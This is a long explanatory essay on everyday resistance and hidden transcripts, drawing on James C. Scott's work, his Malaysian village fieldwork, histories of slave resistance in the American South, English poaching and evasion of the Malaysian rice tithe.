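# Everyday resistance and hidden transcripts among subordinated workers

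## What everyday resistance means and where the idea came from

Social scientists use the term "everyday resistance" for small, mostly undeclared acts by which a weaker party reduces or denies what a stronger one takes from it. Common examples are working slowly, petty theft, tax evasion and pretending to be stupid. The literature mostly covers slaves, serfs, peasants and wage workers, for whom open refusal could mean a whipping, eviction or death. Historians of American slavery began writing about "day-to-day resistance" in the 1940s. Separately, James C. Scott, a political scientist at Yale University, built a general theory from the 1980s onward, starting with a study of a rice-farming village in Malaysia.

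Scott explained the idea most plainly in *Everyday Forms of Resistance* (1989), an essay that pairs quiet acts with open ones that have the same aim. For example, peasants who want to use land owned by the state or a plantation can move onto it in small groups, often at night, and begin using it, which Scott called squatting. They can also march onto it together and announce that it is theirs by right, which he called a land invasion. They may get the use of the land either way.

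The squatters' safety comes partly from concealment and partly from scale, since one family's plot is seldom worth a landlord's trouble. They are also safer because they make no formal claim to the land. Scott illustrated this with two tenant farmers who owe a landlord the same amount of rent. If one has merely failed to pay, he can still make excuses and promise to do better. If the other has declared that he is withholding rent because the land is rightfully his, he can't back down in the same way, and the landlord has a much stronger reason to use force. Squatters can still back down, and they usually leave when armed men arrive and return later. They gain possession in practice, whereas the invaders want the law to recognize it.

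Other pairs work the same way. Soldiers who want out of a war can desert one by one or mutiny. Hungry villagers can storm a granary, or those with routine access can pilfer from it a little at a time.

Scott thought the choice between quiet and open resistance often came down to tactical judgment. Peasants squat on land when they expect troops to respond to an open invasion, and they may stop hiding when that expectation changes. The Diggers, a radical group in the English Revolution, occupied land openly because the balance of power briefly allowed it. Slaves in the American South knew that uprisings ended in death, and Scott took their long preference for flight, pilfering and foot-dragging (deliberately working slowly or badly without openly refusing) as a sensible response to those odds. If he was right, an observer can learn much more from quiet conduct about what people expect to happen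 to them than about what they want. He warned that a historian who counts only open struggle may be measuring nothing but the level of repression.

### Scott's definition

Scott's formal definition, framed around peasants, treats lower-class resistance as any act by which members of a class intend either to soften or refuse the claims that superiors make on the class, or to advance the class's own claims against those superiors. Landlords, moneylenders or the state might claim rents, taxes or deference, for example, while the lower class might claim work, land, charity or respect. These conflicts center on appropriation, a dominant group's taking of labor, goods, rent or taxes. Scott expected every form of appropriation to provoke at least one form of resistance suited to it, which is why the list of techniques is so long and varied.

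Under this definition, one person acting alone can resist, although Scott doubted that anyone manages it entirely alone, since a slave who steals or shirks needs the other slaves to keep quiet. An act that fails or backfires still counts, because only the intent matters. Gossip about a landlord counts too, because deference is one of the things landlords demand. Resistance can also be self-interested. A laborer who hides a sack of grain on the threshing floor feeds the family and also keeps the grain from the landlord.

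Scott limited the definition in a note. It excludes a poor peasant who plows a few furrows into another poor peasant's field, because he is surviving at a neighbor's expense. It can include the rich, however. Scott recognized the same pattern among landowners who disperse their land titles and bribe officials when they expect a land reform, because the state is the stronger party in that conflict.

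The concept's weak point is that intention is hard to establish. People who steal from a master have every reason to hide their motives, and historians still disagree about how to separate resistance from hunger or exhaustion. Scott also had to answer critics who thought the acts too trivial to count as resistance, and he included the historians Eric Hobsbawm and Eugene Genovese among them.

### Transcripts and infrapolitics

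Slow work and theft are easier to sustain when the people who do them can keep up appearances in one place and speak frankly in another. Scott called what happens in these two settings the public transcript and the hidden transcript. The public transcript is what subordinates and superiors say and do in each other's presence, which Scott described as "the open interaction between subordinates and those who dominate" (quoted in Understanding Society's *Analyzing peasant consciousness*, 2009). The hidden transcript is what a group says and does where the other side cannot observe it, such as in the slave quarters. Scott included deeds as well as talk, so poaching, secret trade and feigned ignorance (which makes a failure to comply look innocent) belong to the hidden transcript as much as grumbling does.

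Infrapolitics is James C. Scott's wider term for political struggle that people deliberately keep below the notice of those in power. He explained the word through two comparisons in "The Infrapolitics of Subordinate Groups", the seventh chapter of *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* (1990). Like infrared light, infrapolitics lies outside the visible band, largely because its practitioners want it there. Like infrastructure, it supports what everyone can see, since open movements grow out of informal ties among kin, neighbors and friends. These ties involve no membership lists or manifestos, so they leave very little for police to seize or historians to read.

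In the same chapter Scott sorted domination into three kinds and set an open and a disguised response beside each.

| What the dominant group does | Open resistance | Infrapolitics |
|---|---|---|
| Takes labor, grain or taxes | Petitions, strikes, boycotts, land invasions, revolts | Foot-dragging, poaching, squatting, desertion, evasion |
| Humiliates people and denies them status | Assertions of worth in dress, gesture or speech | Gossip, rumor, tales of revenge, gatherings out of sight |
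| Justifies its rule | Public doctrines of equality or revolution | Folk religion, secret slave worship, legends of bandits and good kings |

### The village behind the theory

Scott had worked out much of this in a far smaller place. In the preface to *Weapons of the Weak* (1985), he complained that scholars of the peasantry, including himself, had spent too long on rebellions. The Vietnam War had made peasant insurgency a fashionable subject, and relying on state archives added to the focus on it, because officials seldom wrote about peasants who were not threatening them. But rebellions were rare and most failed, so Scott wanted to know what peasants did the rest of the time.

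Between 1978 and 1980, James C. Scott spent two years in Malaysia, fourteen months of them in a rice-growing village of about seventy households in the state of Kedah. He called the village "Sedaka" to protect its residents. The district had begun double-cropping (growing two rice crops a year) in 1972. Richer households benefited, while poor households stayed as they were or became worse off. In 1976 combine harvesters arrived and eliminated two-thirds of the paid work open to smallholders and landless laborers.

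Very little of the resulting anger showed in public, where the poor were careful to conform. In private, villagers traded gossip, rude nicknames and accusations. The well-to-do often told stories about a man Scott called Razak, whose family shared three tin plates and two cups and whose small daughter died while Scott was there. Razak's better-off neighbors said he would take wages in advance, in cash or rice, and then not turn up for the work. They cited him as evidence that the poor were becoming lazy, and the subdistrict chief told Scott that Razak had brought his poverty on himself. Scott saw such talk as part of the conflict. Rich and poor in Sedaka largely agreed about what decent conduct was, but they fought over who had fallen short of it.

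The study is especially valuable as evidence because Scott heard both sides, often about the same incident. He did not record ordinary conversations, relying instead on notes he made during or just after them. He spent most of his last two months taking his conclusions back to the villagers, whose criticisms changed the analysis. He also admitted to a growing hidden transcript of his own, since getting along with everyone meant constantly holding back what he thought. But the study covered one village, under a ruling party that needed rural votes, and a Malay rice farmer who shirked risked much less than a slave who did.

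Scott thought the comparison held anyway. He had already suggested in the 1985 preface that Nat Turner's rebellion in Virginia was the wrong place to look for the ordinary contest between slaves and their owners. *Domination and the Arts of Resistance* develops this suggestion into a theory covering slaves, serfs and untouchables (the people at the bottom of the Hindu caste order, who now usually call themselves Dalits). Scott argued that the superiors of all these groups took their labor or goods and humiliated them in the process. For this broader theory, he replaced fieldwork with other scholars' histories, the recollections of the former slave Frederick Douglass, and scenes from novels. Cochrane observes in *Thought Provokers* that the book jumps among its examples, and readers will not often learn how common any one practice was.

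The generalization also depends on Scott's openly stated assumption that most subordinates obey because surveillance and punishment make obedience prudent, and that they have not absorbed their superiors' values. The rival explanation is hegemony, meaning rule that rests on the ruled accepting the rulers' view of what is right or possible, rather than on force alone. Scott was confident that prudence was the better explanation under slavery, serfdom and caste, and wherever landlords combined extraction with insult. He said only that the assumption may hold for prisoners, mental patients, students and employees.

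Scott expected different groups to resist in different ways. In Scott and Vinthagen's *Interview with James C. Scott* (2020), a conversation with the editor of the *Journal of Resistance Studies*, he compared a slave who has a mounted foreman with a whip beside him all day with a sharecropper who runs his own working day and gives up half the harvest at the end of the year. When asked whether the form of domination determines the form of resistance, he said that was his guess. If he is right, we would expect the slave to hold back effort and the sharecropper to hide grain.

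### Day-to-day resistance in the history of slavery

Long before Scott went to Sedaka, American historians were arguing about slaves who worked slowly. Ulrich Bonnell Phillips, a Georgian who wrote *American Negro Slavery* (1918) and *Life and Labor in the Old South* (1929), was the dominant authority in the early twentieth century. He presented the plantation as a school that civilized a backward people. According to Gervase Phillips's *Slave Resistance in the Antebellum South*, Ulrich Phillips knew of many cases in which slaves had attacked their masters or plotted to, but set them aside as "slave crimes." He described field hands who laughed, sang and were sometimes lazy. Because he believed Black people were submissive by race, he saw no need to explain their laziness further.

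Phillips's evidence came mainly from large plantations, so he saw slaves largely through the papers of the largest slaveholders. The Online Books Page notes that he did not study the many small farmers who held only a few slaves. Library of America's *W.E.B. Du Bois (1868–1963)* still credits him with the image of "indulgent masters and happy slaves" that dominated textbooks in the middle of the century.

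W. E. B. Du Bois, the Black sociologist and historian, attacked Phillips in early essays and gave his own account in *Black Reconstruction* (1935). In a passage whose opening Kelley (1996) reprints in *Race Rebels*, Du Bois granted that all observers had found the slaves slow, wasteful and given to malingering. He argued that the cause was economic, not racial, and that any laborers under that much pressure would have responded the same way. In his view, a master could keep them working continuously, but no power could make them work well. He made the same argument in his chapter titles, placing slaves under "The Black Worker" and "The General Strike." Du Bois relied mostly on printed books and government reports, so he mainly contributed a new reading of familiar facts.

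The phrase comes from Raymond and Alice Bauer's "Day to Day Resistance to Slavery," published in the *Journal of Negro History* in 1942. They gathered reports, largely from travelers' accounts and plantation documents, of slow work, broken tools, mistreated animals, feigned illness and, in extreme cases, self-injury and suicide. White witnesses had offered many of these reports as proof that slaves were stupid or idle, but the Bauers concluded that slaves were deeply discontented and deliberately retaliated in indirect ways.

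Kenneth Stampp made the argument in a full-length history, *The Peculiar Institution* (1956), which replaced Phillips's work as the standard account. Stampp returned to the planters' diaries, letters and account books and added court records and newspaper notices for runaways. He assumed that slaves had no special racial temperament. His chapter on resistance is titled "A Troublesome Property." Owners who praised slavery in public had complained in private, year after year, about work that slaves left undone or did badly on purpose.

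The explanation changed between 1918 and 1956, but the basic observation hardly did, and much of the evidence for it came from slaveholders and white travelers throughout. A planter's diary is good evidence that the hoeing went slowly but much poorer evidence of why, so the Bauers' and Stampp's claims about motive are less secure than their claims about conduct. Their view nonetheless became a standard one. The encyclopedia entry *Day-to-Day Resistance* objects to treating Turner's uprising of 1831, the Stono Rebellion of 1739 and similar events as the only direct evidence that slaves resisted. Scott quoted Du Bois in the 1989 essay on the "double life" that subordinate people lead.

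The difficulty in both literatures is that everyday resistance can continue for generations without removing the people in charge. Scott agreed with the French historian Marc Bloch that the patient, silent struggles of rural communities had achieved more than the great insurrections, nearly all of which ended in defeat and massacre. But he conceded that people who never contest the rules openly leave their superiors in command of the public stage. According to their masters, American slaves had been working slowly, stealing and feigning illness for generations. Yet in 1860 the masters still held nearly four million people in slavery, more than ever before.

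## How slow work, feigned ignorance and pilfering succeed under supervision

Slaves kept working slowly and stealing even though slaveholders knew about it and had whips, overseers and the law to use against them. A comparison that economists use to explain crime partly explains why.

Suppose a worker is deciding whether to slack off or take something. Call the gain g, meaning the effort saved or the goods taken. Call the loss that punishment would bring L. Finally, let p be the chance that someone both detects the act and pins it on this particular worker. On average, the worker comes out ahead when

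g > p × L

If a whipping is fifty times as bad as an hour's rest is good, the rest is worth taking as long as the chance of being whipped for it is less than one in fifty.

Identifying who did it is often harder than detecting the act. A planter who counts his hogs knows when one is missing. But if fifty people could have taken it and none of them will talk, he will seldom find the thief, so p can stay low even when he notices every theft.

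The formula simplifies in at least two ways. It assumes that masters left the innocent alone, but many did not. Mattie Logan, enslaved in Mississippi, remembered an overseer who was "always whipping the slaves for no reason at all." Her account is in the National Humanities Center's *Slaves’ Resistance on Southern Plantations*, a selection from the interviews that the Federal Writers' Project, a New Deal agency, held with more than 2,300 former slaves in the 1930s. The threat of whipping deters shirking only to the extent that shirking makes a whipping more likely, so it deters very little if obedient slaves are whipped nearly as often as disobedient ones.

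The formula also assumes that people weigh a disaster by its probability. Scott wrote that quiet techniques "minimize the maximum loss," a more cautious rule that puts much less weight on how likely the worst outcome is than on how bad it could be. If slaves thought this way, they would have cared more about lowering L than p, and would have preferred acts that risked a whipping to acts that risked a hanging.

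### What supervision costs

The master also has to weigh the cost of closer supervision against the output it would recover. In an invented example, fifty workers could each produce one unit a day, but each withholds a tenth of it, so the master loses five units. An extra overseer would cost four units a day and recover half the loss, or two and a half units. Hiring him would leave the master one and a half units worse off, so a master who cares only about output will put up with the slow work.

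On the same figures, if each worker withholds 16 percent of a day's output, the overseer just pays for himself, because he recovers half of the eight missing units and costs four. Below 16 percent, he costs more than he recovers. Nobody on a plantation had such figures, but slaves could see when an owner began asking questions, and could speed up for a while. Scott thought one of the main advantages of everyday resistance was that people can increase it gradually and adjust it to the opposition they meet.

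Real masters probably paid for more supervision than this arithmetic would justify, because they wanted obedience for its own sake. Historian Stephanie Camp, who wrote *Closer to Freedom* (2004) about enslaved women's everyday resistance, told the University of Washington that slaveholders thought their authority suffered whenever slaves were not where they had been ordered to be. An owner who felt this way may have thought it reasonable to spend four units to recover two and a half.

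Still, if the comparison holds, slow work and theft should vary with supervision, and historians can check whether they do. Franklin and Schweninger (2000), in *Runaway Slaves*, drew on planters' papers, court petitions and newspapers, and concluded that the frequency of such acts varied from plantation to plantation, depending partly on how masters responded, how much control overseers and owners had, and how near the plantation was to a town.

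Southern owners often rented slaves out for up to a year, so these slaves spent most of their time out of their owners' sight. One white widow hired out a man named Feriley to support herself and her three children, but he kept most of the wages. Ruth Riley, another widow, relied in her old age on income from hiring out a teenage slave called Ephraim. He refused to go to certain employers and wandered away from others. Riley knew what he was doing, so p was high, but she described herself as "unable to govern" him, so L was close to zero.

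Edward Covey's farm in Maryland was at the opposite extreme. Thomas Auld, who held Frederick Douglass as a slave, sent him there in January 1834 to be "broken." Covey whipped him every week for the first six months. *My Bondage and My Freedom* describes Covey as a poor tenant farmer and former overseer. He knew what a man or boy could do in a day and held both to it. He sometimes worked in the field himself, and with only three regular hands on the farm, a slow worker was easy to notice. Covey could also leave the field without losing much control over it, because he "had the faculty of making us feel that he was always present." Workers act on how likely they think it is that they are being watched, and Covey could keep them thinking it was likely without paying an overseer or being there himself.

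### Slow work

Most plantations were harder to supervise than Covey's. The slaves in Franklin and Schweninger's records took unscheduled breaks and left tasks unfinished. Some "chopped" cotton (thinned the young plants with a hoe) so carelessly that they cut the crop nearly to fodder. Others damaged the rice or sugar they were harvesting.

Careless work is harder to detect than a work stoppage. An overseer riding past a field can see whether the hoes are moving, but he can't easily see whether each one is cutting weeds or cotton. By the time the damage shows, several people may have worked the same row. It is also hard to prove that someone broke a hoe on purpose, since tools break in honest use. The encyclopedia entry *Day-to-Day Resistance* lists breaking equipment among the ways slaves slowed the pace of work.

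Slowness is easiest to hide in a group. An overseer can't see how hard someone is trying, so he compares workers with one another. If everyone in a gang moves at the same moderate speed, he learns nothing from the comparison and has to rely on his own idea of what a day's work should be. But if one person finishes early, the others look slow. The gang therefore has good reason to restrain its fastest members, and anyone who wants to work slowly depends on their cooperation.

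Fast workers also have a reason to go along with a slowdown, because a good day can raise the quota for later days. On cotton plantations, slaveholders weighed and recorded what each person picked. According to the Searchable Museum's online exhibit *A Punishing System*, a full sack weighed 75 to 100 pounds, and each picker had to fill three to five a day. Slaveholders often whipped pickers severely for missing the quota, and they raised it the next day for those who met it.

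Another invented case shows how this affects a person's incentives. A woman has a quota of 250 pounds a day but could pick 280. She picks 280 once, and her master makes that the new quota. If sixty days of picking remain, she must now pick an extra 1,800 pounds of cotton for nothing, so she would have done much better to stop at 250.

Slow work was hard to hide when picking, because each person's harvest was weighed separately every evening and anyone below quota was almost certain to be caught. Pickers had to keep the quota itself low by never showing their full speed. Masters understood this, and some had a new hand whipped through the first day to find out the most he or she could pick.

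Slaves could also cheat the scale. Macmillan's textbook chapter *Resistance and Rebellion* mentions some who put rocks in their cotton bags before the weighing. They were most likely to be caught while the bag was on the scale. Once everyone's cotton lay in a common heap, a master who found a rock would have had trouble telling whose it was.

Field hands' incentives to work slowly are easier to document than any agreement among them to hold a certain pace. They would have made any such agreement out of the overseer's hearing, and they may often have needed no discussion, because anyone who had seen a quota go up knew that a fast day could lead to a higher one.

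### Illness and ignorance

Slow work lowers p by making it hard to tell who is at fault. With a good excuse, the master knows who failed to do the work but not whether the failure was deliberate.

Feigned illness appears in nearly every list of slave resistance, including Franklin and Schweninger's. It could work partly because pain and weakness are hard to observe, and partly because the sick person was the master's property. Suppose, using invented figures, that a field hand would sell for a thousand dollars and a day's labor is worth one dollar. A master who sends a supposedly sick hand to the field gains a dollar if the hand is faking. If the hand is ill and the work kills him, the master loses a thousand. On these figures, he should accept the excuse whenever the chance of killing the hand is more than one in a thousand, even if he thinks the hand is probably lying. Many masters drove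 sick people to work anyway, but the potential financial loss gave slaves some bargaining power that free workers lack, because a free worker's death costs an employer very little.

Feigned ignorance relied on the masters' low opinion of slaves. The Macmillan chapter describes slaves who pretended to be too thickheaded to follow the simplest instruction. The less competent a master thought slaves were, the less reason he had to take a botched job as a sign of defiance. Suppose that a defiant slave would always botch the job. If the master thinks that a willing slave would botch it only one time in twenty, then a defiant slave is twenty times as likely to fail, and the master should become very suspicious when the job is botched. If he thinks that a willing slave would fail half the time, then a defiant one is only twice as likely to fail, and he has much less reason for suspicion.

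Camp found the same habit of mind among whites who interpreted slow work and missed days as Black laziness. Ulrich Phillips still accepted that explanation in 1918.

The excuse did not always save the slave from a whipping, since masters also whipped people for stupidity, but it probably made the whipping lighter. W. B. Allen, enslaved in Alabama, told his interviewer that slaves sometimes said hard things to the man whipping them, and that the master or overseer "laid the lash on all the harder" when a slave showed spirit. If Allen was right, a slave who passed for a fool avoided the extra punishment for defiance. In the formula, the pose lowers L even when p is one.

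Some slaves feigned ignorance for years. Hal Hutson, enslaved in Tennessee, was fourteen when his master began sending him to school to look after the master's children. He had to stay until lessons ended, so he listened and learned to read, write and do arithmetic. He kept this secret because he expected a terrible whipping if he was caught. The white children must have found out, since Hutson said they later asked him to teach them arithmetic. His safety then depended on them keeping the secret too.

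Pleading ignorance did not protect a slave whose master refused to listen. Covey ordered Douglass, who had never driven oxen, to fetch wood with an unbroken pair. They bolted twice and smashed a gate, and Covey flogged him for breaking gates and wasting time. Douglass wrote that pleading his real ignorance would have done no good. Other masters knew that slaves were fooling them but could do little with the knowledge. *Day-to-Day Resistance* quotes a Georgia planter who complained that slaves were so deceitful that he "could never in a single instance decipher" a slave's character. He no longer thought them simple, but he still couldn't tell which of them was lying on a given day.

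Feigned ignorance could hide a theft, as in a story that Josie Jordan, born in Tennessee during the Civil War, heard from her mother. On a plantation where the slaves were badly underfed, the master had seven fat hogs ready for slaughter. One of the strongest men went out before the morning horn and hit each hog between the eyes with a mallet. A field boy then told the master, the day before the planned slaughter, that all the hogs had died. The master found a crowd of slaves looking mournfully at the meat and asked what the illness was. They told him it was "malitis" and acted as if they were afraid to touch the animals. There was no other meat on the place, so the master had the hogs dressed, but he was afraid to eat the meat himself and gave all of it to the slaves.

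Jordan's mother told this as a funny story and may have embellished it over the years, but the method makes sense. The master knew he had lost seven hogs but never learned that anyone had taken them, so he had no reason to look for a thief.

### Taking and stealing

Pilfering was usually much less elaborate. Franklin and Schweninger found that slaves took livestock, liquor, tobacco, cotton, corn, money, watches and nearly anything else that was not locked up. Slaves sometimes found the key and took locked goods too.

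Food was especially good to steal because eating it destroyed the evidence. The hard part was taking it. Richard Carruthers, enslaved in Tennessee and Texas, said that a chicken was easy enough but a pig was a real problem, because you had to catch it by the snout so that it couldn't squeal and hold it tight while you used the knife.

House servants had better access to food and faced different risks. Sophia Word, enslaved in Kentucky, was baking when she put some cookies aside on a chair for herself. When her mistress came in, Word threw a cushion over them. The mistress's parrot cried out "Mistress burn," the mistress looked under the cushion, and Word got a whipping. Word killed the parrot the next day, and her mistress often wondered who had done it.

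Hunger explains much of this. UNCG Libraries' *Stolen Horse*, an account of theft in North Carolina, concludes that most slaves took food to make up for an inadequate diet, though some took goods to trade. It quotes John Little, who said he went out to steal a chicken, goose or pig because he was only half fed. Morris Hillyer, enslaved in Georgia, told of a judge who bought slaves with a reputation for thieving, gave each of them the key to everything on the place and told them to help themselves. Once they had eaten all they wanted, they stopped stealing. The judge had reduced g in the formula, because people who have eaten will risk much less for a ham than people who are starving.

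Many slaves also justified pilfering by distinguishing between "taking" from a master and "stealing" from another slave. Mary Raines, enslaved in South Carolina, took jam, biscuits and molasses for herself when she served them to the white children of the house. "I never call it stealin'," she said. Carruthers reasoned that a slave who didn't get enough to eat still had to keep working in the field. Carter Jackson, who stole chickens, said that the slaves had earned what they ate. Another common argument was that, under the law of slavery, the master owned both the chicken and the person who ate it, so he had lost nothing.

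The historian Alex Lichtenstein used this distinction to argue that theft was part of a continuing dispute over what masters owed their slaves, and not only a response to hunger. The *Stolen Horse* account also describes slaves who rejected the slaveholders' morality as hypocritical. It is difficult to say whether hunger or the principle came first in any one case, since a hungry person has a motive to find a principle that permits eating. But if the principle were only an excuse, it is hard to see why it would condemn stealing from a neighbor, whose food was closer and less well guarded.

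Whatever its origin, the distinction made taking only from the master safer as well as easier to justify. A slave whose own chicken disappeared had a reason to complain to someone in authority, but slaves lost nothing when the master's chicken disappeared, and might get some of it. By treating theft from each other as a real offense, slaves limited the number of people who had a reason to inform.

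### Short absences

Slaves could also withhold labor by leaving temporarily, which historians call truancy to distinguish it from attempts to escape for good. TheCollector's *Here Is How Women Resisted Slavery in the American South* quotes Lorenzo Ivy, a former slave, who recalled that some people went to the woods for a week or two to rest from field work, "and then they come on back."

Truancy was particularly common among women. *Fugitivism* (2016), a study of runaway slaves, summarizes Camp's book as showing that women fled to distant places much less often than men, mostly because they had families to care for. Instead they slipped away to the woods for a time. Some left their cabins only for an evening, to worship or to dance. The law barred both sexes from traveling without a pass, but in the plantation journals Camp studied, owners made exceptions for men, whose work sometimes required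 travel. She found only two or three references to women who had permission. The Lowcountry Digital History Initiative's *Escaping Slavery* adds that women therefore knew less of the country beyond their own neighborhood. It reports historians' estimate that women made up 19 percent of runaways across the South between 1838 and 1860. Women's true share may be higher, since owners often didn't advertise for someone who had been gone only a few days.

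An overseer would notice an empty place in the row by breakfast and know whose it was, so concealment can't explain how truants got away with leaving, if they did. The truant's advantage was that the owner had to search for her or wait. A search meant paying for dogs, searchers or a newspaper notice. If he waited, she would probably come back at no charge, but he would lose her labor until she did.

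This gave the truant some bargaining power. Ophelia Settle Egypt, a sociologist who interviewed more than a hundred former slaves in 1929 and 1930, mostly in Tennessee and Kentucky, found that when a slave left over a particular grievance, the master might send word that the slave could come home without punishment. Egypt also explained in *Unruly Slaves (Fighters for Freedom)* that some owners hid slaves who had run back to them from a cruel employer. Tennessee law let the owner collect the full hiring fee anyway, so he could protect his property from damage and still get paid. These slaves had little to lose if caught because their owner and their employer had different interests in them.

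Most truants were not so lucky. Camp listed shooting, whipping, shackles, weeks with a ball and chain, and sale as possible punishments for missing work. On one Louisiana plantation, an eighteen-year-old woman went into the woods, and the overseer found her lying in the bushes at the bottom of a gully. In Franklin and Schweninger's account, he gave her thirty or forty lashes across the shoulders, then kept whipping her until she screamed for mercy. Afterward he said that she had meant to cheat him out of a day's work, "and she has done it, too," then complained about how lazy slaves were. He had seen that she acted deliberately but still gave the usual explanation of laziness, and this did not make the beating any less severe.

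Enslaved people ran away even when they knew the risks. Harriett Robinson, enslaved in Texas, remembered her stepfather, Isom, coming to the front door of the big house after one of his absences to report that he was back. The master sent him to the kitchen for breakfast. When he had finished, they gave him three hundred lashes, and he ran off again. It is hard to explain Isom's choice as a weighing of risks and benefits unless he valued his time away enormously. Camp similarly argued that slaves' willingness to risk so much for a few days away showed how much those days mattered to them. Some historians had dismissed such truancy as a way of letting off steam.

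### Why these acts need other people's silence

Truants needed food while they were hiding. Emanuel Elmore of South Carolina had heard that his mother hid in the woods after she was sold to a new owner, and lived on rabbits and squirrels she caught and bread other slaves brought her. One of the former slaves Egypt interviewed said that runaways came home at night for food and went out again. Anyone in the quarters could have ended such an absence by telling the overseer. They could also have reported thefts, false illnesses and the truth about the seven hogs. Seventy people, if Jordan's mother had the number right, kept quiet about the hogs.

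Besides keeping quiet, slaves sometimes warned one another about patrollers, white men who looked for slaves traveling without a pass. Millie Williams, enslaved in Tennessee and Texas, said that when field hands saw a patroller ride by, one of them would begin murmuring "patter de pat," the next would take it up, and soon the whole field was doing it, alerting everyone within earshot.

The agreement could cover much worse things than theft. A former slave from Franklin, Tennessee told Egypt about a group who were burning leaves while the overseer stood with his back to the fire. They knocked him into it and he burned to death. The man said nobody found out what had happened. Any of them could presumably have saved himself by naming the others, but apparently none did.

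Masters tried to break the slaves' silence by offering rewards, sometimes very small ones. Anna Baker was a bright child enslaved in Alabama, and her master promised her "somp'n' good" if she listened to the slaves and told him what they said about running off. She pretended to play near the old people and reported what she heard. She also played near the white people and reported their talk to the slaves, and she didn't think it had ever occurred to her master that she would.

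A slave who considered informing had to weigh the reward against life among the people he had informed on. He usually had no way to leave, and he might need them to bring him food if he hid in the woods or to cover for him on a bad day. This may explain why people kept silent as often as they did, even where they disliked each other. In the preface to *Weapons of the Weak*, Scott wrote that the techniques of everyday resistance require little or no coordination. They do require silence, but people can keep silent without agreeing to it beforehand.

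Scott's fullest example of such silence is English poaching, which he thought was almost certainly the country's most popular crime between about 1650 and 1850. Poaching included taking game, fish and firewood, cutting turf, digging clay or coal, gathering rushes and herbs, and grazing animals on land that belonged to the gentry or the crown. Country people had done most of these things for generations and believed they had a right to, so they carried on as changes in property law made them crimes.

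Forests are difficult to guard. A guard at the door can protect a central granary, but firewood lies all over a forest and anyone may be collecting it. Gamekeepers who met poachers were often outnumbered. Scott, citing the historian E. P. Thompson, reports that threats, beatings, burned cottages and the occasional murder frightened many keepers into doing nothing. He thought the neighbors mattered at least as much as the terrain. If local people had been willing to testify in court, catching the offenders would have been simple. Such widespread poaching was possible only because the villages approved of it or at least tolerated it.

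Each poacher was also safer when more people poached. If a forest's keepers can make twenty arrests a year, a hundred poachers each run a one-in-five risk of arrest. With a thousand poachers and the same number of arrests, the risk falls to one in fifty. The risk, p, therefore depends on how many others poach. Scott described how this process could reinforce itself. If the authorities punish the taking of rabbits less often for a few months, more people take rabbits, and the practice may grow into a custom or even a right.

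Parliament responded in the eighteenth century with the Black Act. According to Scott, the law made it a capital offense merely to go about the woods in disguise, on the assumption that anyone dressed that way was poaching. This raised the penalty, L, about as high as it can go. It also raised the probability of punishment, p, because a prosecutor no longer had to connect the accused with a deer, although somebody still had to identify the man in disguise.

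### The Malaysian tithe

The case with the best numbers comes from the rice villages where Scott did his fieldwork. The Islamic tithe, or *zakat*, is a tenth of the gross harvest, which farmers pay in grain to support charity and education. Until 1960 it was local and voluntary. The provincial authorities then took over its collection and required farmers to register their acreage and yields. Villagers opposed the new system so unanimously that Scott had little trouble learning how they evaded it. They used four methods:

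- Some farmers, particularly smallholders and tenants, never registered their land with the tithe agent.
- Others registered but reported less land or a smaller crop than they had.
- Some then delivered less rice than even the false report required.
- The rice they handed over was the worst they had. It might be damp or sprouting, or bulked out with straw and stones.

The last three work best in combination. For example, a farmer who harvests a hundred sacks of rice and owes the state a tenth might report only half his crop, which reduces his bill from ten sacks to five. He then delivers three sacks, a third of which is straw, stones and spoiled grain. The state ends up with two sacks of usable rice, though he has never refused to pay.

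Scott's real figures were similar. In a local sample that he considered probably representative, farmers delivered on average less than a fifth of the ten percent that the law required, or under two sacks in every hundred harvested. Nobody rioted, petitioned or demonstrated. There were no leaders for the government to arrest or buy off, and the tithe remained in force on paper. An outsider could have discovered the shortfall only by comparing harvests with tithe receipts.

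The farmers had reasons beyond thrift for evading the tithe. People who grew other crops paid nothing, and neither did landlords who didn't farm, businessmen or officials. The weighing was irregular, and none of the rice had ever come back to the village to help its poor. Most villagers still made voluntary tithe gifts to poor relatives, neighbors, religious teachers and harvest laborers, so they evidently objected to the way the state took the grain and weren't just making excuses to keep it. This shared objection kept them from reporting one another.

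The government could have collected more rice by hiring more staff, raising the penalties and prosecuting thousands of cases, but Scott doubted that the extra rice would have covered the expense. A master deciding how much to spend on overseers faced a similar choice. But the ruling party also needed the votes of Muslim farmers and judged that it couldn't risk alienating them. Slaveholders didn't depend on slaves' votes, so the Malaysian case is a poor guide to how much slaves could have withheld by the same means.

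French peasants, who had no vote to protect them, also evaded the Catholic Church's tithe for centuries, until the Revolution. They sometimes rioted or petitioned against it, but Scott concluded from the work of French historians that quiet evasion did most to keep actual payments manageable. In Malaysia, he expected evasion to become harder to stop the longer it went on, because farmers would come to see underpaying as allowed. A later government that wanted its full ten percent would have to demand it from farmers used to paying less than two.

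## What subordinates say in private and how they disguise it in public

Colonel Edward Lloyd of Maryland owned so many slaves that he didn't know all of them by sight, and some of them didn't know him. In *My Bondage and My Freedom*, Frederick Douglass describes how Lloyd met one of them on the road and asked whether his master treated him well. The man said no, because his master worked him too hard, though he got enough to eat. Lloyd rode on without saying who he was. A few weeks later the overseer told the man that he was being sold to a Georgia slave trader for having found fault with his master. Douglass thought such episodes helped explain why slaves nearly always told strangers that they were contented and their masters were kind.

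If contented and miserable slaves give strangers the same answer, we learn almost nothing from it. Scott encountered a milder form of this problem in Malaysia. In *Dans le dos du pouvoir* (2008), a French-language interview with Vacarme, he said that poor villagers gave him one version of an event when they were alone with him and another when richer neighbors were present. The rich gave him a third version when he saw them alone. He began arranging his interviews so that he could compare the versions, and the idea of the hidden transcript developed from that practice.

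People may also feign deference to get something. Scott's example was a Black sharecropper in the South, whose life story appears in *All God's Dangers*. The man needed a loan from his landlord, so he bowed and scraped until he got it, then went home delighted at having fooled a white man. Scott granted that the act may still have strengthened the racial hierarchy, since the landlord saw only the deference.

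### How a hidden transcript forms

In Scott's account, a hidden transcript begins with an insult or injury that the victim can't safely answer on the spot. His favorite literary example is Mrs. Poyser, a tenant farmer's wife in George Eliot's novel *Adam Bede*, who rehearses speeches against the squire and curses him behind his back long before she confronts him. Her private anger becomes a hidden transcript when she shares it with people who have suffered the same treatment, because they can recognize the complaint, add their own and pass it on. Slaves on a plantation shared an overseer, so a complaint about one whipping could easily grow into a common view of overseers.

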